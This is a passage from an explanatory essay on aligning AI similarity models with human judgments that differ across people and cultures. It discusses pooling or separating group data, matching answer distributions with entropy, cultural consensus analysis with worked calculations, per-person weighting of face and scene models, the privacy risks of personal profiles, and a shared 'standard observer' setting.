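Groups may need separate settings for some properties but not others. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, the English and Japanese survey results had correlations above 0.9 for which experiences evoked fear, sadness or amusement, but about zero for arousal, or how stirred up people felt. A developer with results like these could pool the two groups' data on fear and keep their data on arousal separate.

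Separate references require collecting more data, though perhaps not as much as the size of THINGS suggests. Andrews's team trained a model of face similarity on an eighth of its data, about 72,000 choices, and the model still predicted people's choices better than models built to recognize faces or label their features. Everyday objects vary in more ways than faces, so a model of their similarity would probably need more data.

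The main objection is that a group label can give someone the wrong setting. A person in Milan who groups things by connection would get the northern Italian setting, though the southern one might suit them better. Letting people switch settings would solve some of this. Researchers could also group people by their answers, without asking where they live.

### Matching the spread of answers

A model could also aim to reproduce how people's judgments are divided. Muttenthaler's team trained AligNet's teacher on estimated probabilities, but it would be safer to have many people judge each triplet and train on the actual proportion who chose each answer.

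Andrews's team tested whether their model was unsure about the same faces as people were. They collected 22 to 25 judgments on each of 1,000 triplets and measured how evenly the answers were spread with a quantity called entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{r=1}^{3} p_r \log p_r$$

Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the three answers are equally popular. The model's entropy tracked people's entropy better than the comparison models' did, although its training data had only one answer per triplet. So a model can learn something about disagreement even when each question is asked only once, presumably because it combines answers about similar faces.

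However, comparing entropy alone is not enough. Entropy is the same whether 70% of people reject the grass, 20% the chicken and 10% the cow, or 70% reject the cow, 20% the chicken and 10% the grass. A model's answers can therefore have the same entropy as people's even if the model favours an answer that few people choose. Researchers should compare the model's and people's probabilities for each answer.

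Even a model that perfectly matches the split in people's answers leaves a practical problem, because software often has to do one thing. If 70% of people would call a picture a chicken, a photo search still has to either show it or leave it out. When people are likely to disagree, the search can show some results of each kind or ask the user what they meant. Both options require predicting when people will disagree, which the model can do without being able to predict which answer a particular user would give.

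### Keeping what people share

Another approach is to fit a model only to judgments on which people agree. The NIGHTS dataset takes a crude version of this approach and excludes every triplet that drew conflicting votes. Anthropologists have a more careful method, *cultural consensus analysis*, which uses the pattern of agreement across many questions to test whether a single set of answers fits everyone.

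Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus* for fieldworkers who get conflicting answers and don't know which are right. They reasoned that people who know a subject agree with each other. Tennis players, for example, will give much the same answers about tennis, while people who have never played will guess, and their guesses will differ.

The method makes three assumptions: one answer key applies to everyone, people answer independently, and each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Romney and colleagues call this likelihood the person's *competence*, *D*. Someone who doesn't know picks at random from the *L* possible answers. Two people therefore give the same answer with probability

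$$m_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

The first term covers questions to which both know the answer, and the second covers matches that involve a guess. Rearranging the formula removes the lucky matches:

$$D_iD_j = \frac{L\,m_{ij}-1}{L-1}$$

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Caro do an odd-one-out task, where *L* is 3. Ana and Ben match on 60% of triplets, Ana and Caro on 65.3%, and Ben and Caro on 53.3%. The corrected figures are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30, which are enough to calculate each person's competence without an answer key. Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by the third gives her competence squared, 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.5 for Ben and 0.6 for Caro.

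With more people, there are more equations than unknowns, and no set of values ever fits them all exactly. Researchers then use factor analysis to find one number per person, so that the product of any two people's numbers comes as close as possible to the corrected figure for that pair. The analysis also shows how much of the pattern a second set of numbers, or factor, would explain. Romney's team consider a single answer key justified if everybody's number on the first factor is positive and that factor explains several times as much as the second.

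Once the competences are known, each person's answers are weighted accordingly. If someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with 0.2 answers "false", the probability that "true" is correct is about 86%.

The team checked this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions about general knowledge. The first factor was 13.95 and the second 2.71. The researchers estimated the students' competences without the answer key, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on whether the last name of the star of *Spartacus* was Burton, because most students wrongly thought it was.

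People in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, so a single answer key fitted them all. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. Analysing the other 12 alone didn't produce a shared key either. The town therefore had a consensus about contagion but not about remedies, so an average of the answers about remedies wouldn't have described anyone's beliefs.

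Where a consensus exists, the method needs few people. Nine people can settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions at 99% confidence if their average competence is 0.7, while it takes 23 people if their average competence is 0.5.

### Is similarity a matter of knowledge?

Romney and colleagues warn that their method is for shared beliefs, not personal preferences. Similarity judgments reflect both. Someone who rejects the chicken isn't ignorant about chickens, but the method can only count their disagreement as a lack of knowledge.

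That could hide a minority. Suppose 90 people always group by kind and ten always group by connection. If every triplet sets kind against connection, the two sides never give the same answer, the ten get negative values, and the test fails, as it should. But if only one triplet in ten sets them against each other, people on different sides give the same answer 90% of the time. The corrected figure is then 0.85, and the first factor is about 38 times as large as the second. The data pass the test easily, and the ten look only a little less competent than the rest, at 0.87 instead of nearly 1.

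Researchers can avoid this by separately analysing the triplets that set one kind of similarity against another. This only works if everyone judged the same triplets, which rules out most of THINGS, but the data from the 30 people who judged the same 1,000 triplets would be a good place to start.

Consensus is also a poor guide when a question has a right answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that these consensus methods assume the consensus answer is correct. If everyone in a sample sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, such a method will assign high confidence to the answer that the two lines differ in length, although they are equal.

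Newer versions don't assume a single answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that allows several, so researchers can group people by how similarly they answer instead of by nationality. The model also estimates whether someone uses a wide or narrow part of a rating scale and whether their ratings run high or low, which would help with similarity ratings.

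Keeping only shared structure also has a drawback, because a model fitted to cleaned-up data may predict more agreement than there is. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, found something like this in language models that had no such training. They had ten models answer the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, as if they came from each of ten countries. They measured agreement by how much of the variation one factor explained, both among the models and among real respondents. The models agreed more than people did on 10 of 12 topics in the countries they classed as multicultural, and on 8 of 12 in the others.

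On religious values in the multicultural countries, the models' consensus answers matched people's on every question, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. This may be partly because language models resemble one another, so the result doesn't directly measure how a single model represents disagreement.

Leaving out the disputed triplets also doesn't make a model neutral about them. The model will still treat the cow as closer to either the chicken or the grass, depending on its earlier training rather than on people's judgments. That may be acceptable in practice, because correcting the model that put lizards near plants requires only judgments that nearly everyone shares.

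### Asking the people who will use it

If a model has a known purpose, its makers can recruit the people who will use it. For a tool that helps Cameroonian farmers search photographs of crops, those farmers are surely better judges than Mechanical Turk workers, and they may also know more about the crops. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which James Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. The women agreed with each other more than the men did, and he concluded that the women knew more about manioc. A sample balanced by sex would have been a worse reference for manioc than the women alone.

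People who are affected by a system but never use it are a harder case. If police search a photo collection for faces like a suspect's, the officers are the users, but the people whose faces come up have more to lose. The two groups may well disagree about which faces look alike. But whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, so the developers can test for false matches instead of relying on either group's judgment. The people at risk could then help decide how many false matches are tolerable, which is not a question about perception.

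There is little evidence for this option. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) applies consensus analysis to what the public thinks about responsible AI, again allowing more than one consensus. That could show whether the people affected want the same thing, but it doesn't test fitting a model to their similarity judgments. The approach is also of little help for general-purpose models, because their future users are unknown when the judgments have to be collected.

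### Fitting the model to one person

The remaining option is to give everyone their own reference, as Andrews and colleagues did for faces. They had 1,645 Mechanical Turk workers make 638,180 judgments about which of three people looked least like the other two. Unlike most such datasets, theirs records who made each judgment and that worker's self-reported age, nationality, ancestry and gender. The paper cites a review in which only five of 113 publications gave any demographic information about the people who labelled the data.

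The model describes each face with a list of numbers *x* and each worker with a list of weights *v*, all between 0 and 1. For worker *a*, the similarity of faces *i* and *j* is

$$s_a(i,j) = \sum_d v_{ad}^2\,x_{id}\,x_{jd}$$

A worker with a weight of 0.5 for a property counts it a quarter as much as one with a weight of 1. The model, not the researchers, selected the properties, finding 22 that helped to predict the choices. These included face width, age, facial hair and ancestry, as well as smiling, although workers had been instructed to ignore expressions.

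To test whether the personal weights mattered, the researchers used 80,300 judgments of faces that were not in the model's training data. The model predicted 61.7% of the choices with each worker's own weights, and 52.8% when the researchers shuffled the workers' identities so that it used someone else's weights.

The drop of nearly nine points is good evidence that the workers weren't interchangeable, but it overstates the benefit of personal weights, because a stranger's weights can be worse than average ones. Higashi also compared personal weights with a model that treats everyone alike, using the same dataset, and found a gain of about six points.

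Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, did something similar with photographs of everyday scenes. Eight people each spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 pictures inside a circle, with similar ones close together. The team then adapted DreamSim to each person. DreamSim encodes a picture as 1,792 numbers, and the researchers left these alone but learned a personal weight for every one of them:

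$$S_k(i,j) = \cos(w_k \odot e_i,\; w_k \odot e_j)$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is DreamSim's list of numbers for picture *i*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is person *k*'s list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. Because 1,792 weights are a lot to learn from 100 pictures, a penalty kept them close to 1, and setting them all to 1 gives the unadapted model.

The team fitted the weights on 80 pictures, tested them on the other 20, and repeated this with different splits. The average correlation with a person's own judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and it rose for all eight people. Some of the gain may not come from fitting to the individual, however. DreamSim learned from triplets within a single category, so any adjustment towards arrangements of varied scenes might have helped. Fitting the weights to the other seven people's arrangements would show how much of the gain doesn't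 depend on the individual.

Another part of the study provides stronger evidence that something personal was involved. The same eight people had looked at thousands of photographs in a brain scanner, and each had a *brain-encoding model*, a network that predicts their brain's response to a picture. Chong and colleagues tuned two versions of each model, one with ordinary DreamSim and one with the personal version. To test whether people who judged pictures alike also had models that represented pictures alike, they correlated the similarity of judgments with the similarity of models across the 28 pairs of people.

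| Brain-encoding model | Correlation with the person's own judgments | Correlation with who judged like whom | Relative change in accuracy on brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | −0.026 | none |
| Tuned with ordinary DreamSim | 0.287 | −0.099 | −7.1% |
| Tuned with personal DreamSim | 0.377 | 0.508 | −9.2% |

Ordinary DreamSim brought the models closer to people's judgments, but only personal tuning recovered which people judged similarly. A model's average score can therefore rise even if the model has learned nothing about how individuals differ. Eight people is a very small sample, and the loss of accuracy varied considerably between them, but the pattern held in all ten repetitions with different divisions of the pictures.

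Personalization can take less data than its critics usually claim. Higashi needed only 10 to 20 judgments per person, mostly for faces and artworks. A 45-minute test is certainly longer than most users would accept, but Andrews's team suggest choosing each new triplet based on what it would reveal about the person answering, which should shorten the test.

### Group labels or personal profiles?

Labels such as nationality are easy to obtain, and a developer often has them before a user has judged anything. But they may miss most of the relevant differences between people. In the eight-language study by Fu and colleagues, about 30% of the variation was neither common to everyone nor due to language. Some of that was surely noise, but personal differences could still be several times as large as those between languages.

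Personal profiles capture more but are also more sensitive. Andrews's team tested whether a worker's background could be predicted from the worker's weights. Given one worker from each of the two largest nationalities, a simple classifier identified them correctly about 86% to 88% of the time, and it did about as well for ancestry. Higashi's much shorter profiles revealed almost nothing about background. A company that collects detailed similarity judgments could therefore learn things about its users that they never agreed to disclose. Keeping the weights on the user's own device would reduce that risk.

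These results are compatible with the finding that labels leave out a lot. It may be possible to infer someone's nationality from their profile even though we can infer little about the rest of the profile from their nationality.

The two can also work together. A model could start from weights common to everyone, add an adjustment for the user's group if there is good evidence for one, and add a personal adjustment as the user makes judgments:

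$$w_k = \bar{w} + g_{c(k)} + \delta_k$$

Here *w̄* is the common starting point, *g* is the adjustment for person *k*'s group *c*, and *δ* is the person's own adjustment, which is zero for a new user. Someone who doesn't want to state a group can also leave *g* at zero. With enough judgments, *δ* would correct for a group label that fits badly.

None of this helps when many people have to share one setting. A museum has to arrange its online collection in one order, and a team that labels ten million triplets for other developers has to publish one set of labels. Colour science has used such a compromise for decades, called the *standard observer*. It is a fixed description of how an average person's eyes respond to light, and it lets a factory and its customer agree on a colour. *A Quantitative Theory of Human Color Choices* notes that using a standard observer keeps the calculations manageable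 but makes it harder to account for systematic differences between groups.

A standard observer for similarity would be harder to defend, because people probably differ more in their reasons for grouping a cow with a chicken than in how their eyes work. If a shared system needs one anyway, its developers should probably recruit a wide sample of likely users and fit the common setting mainly to triplets on which consensus analysis finds a single answer key. For the disputed triplets, they should publish how people divided and who they were, so that anyone who adapts the model later can choose differently.
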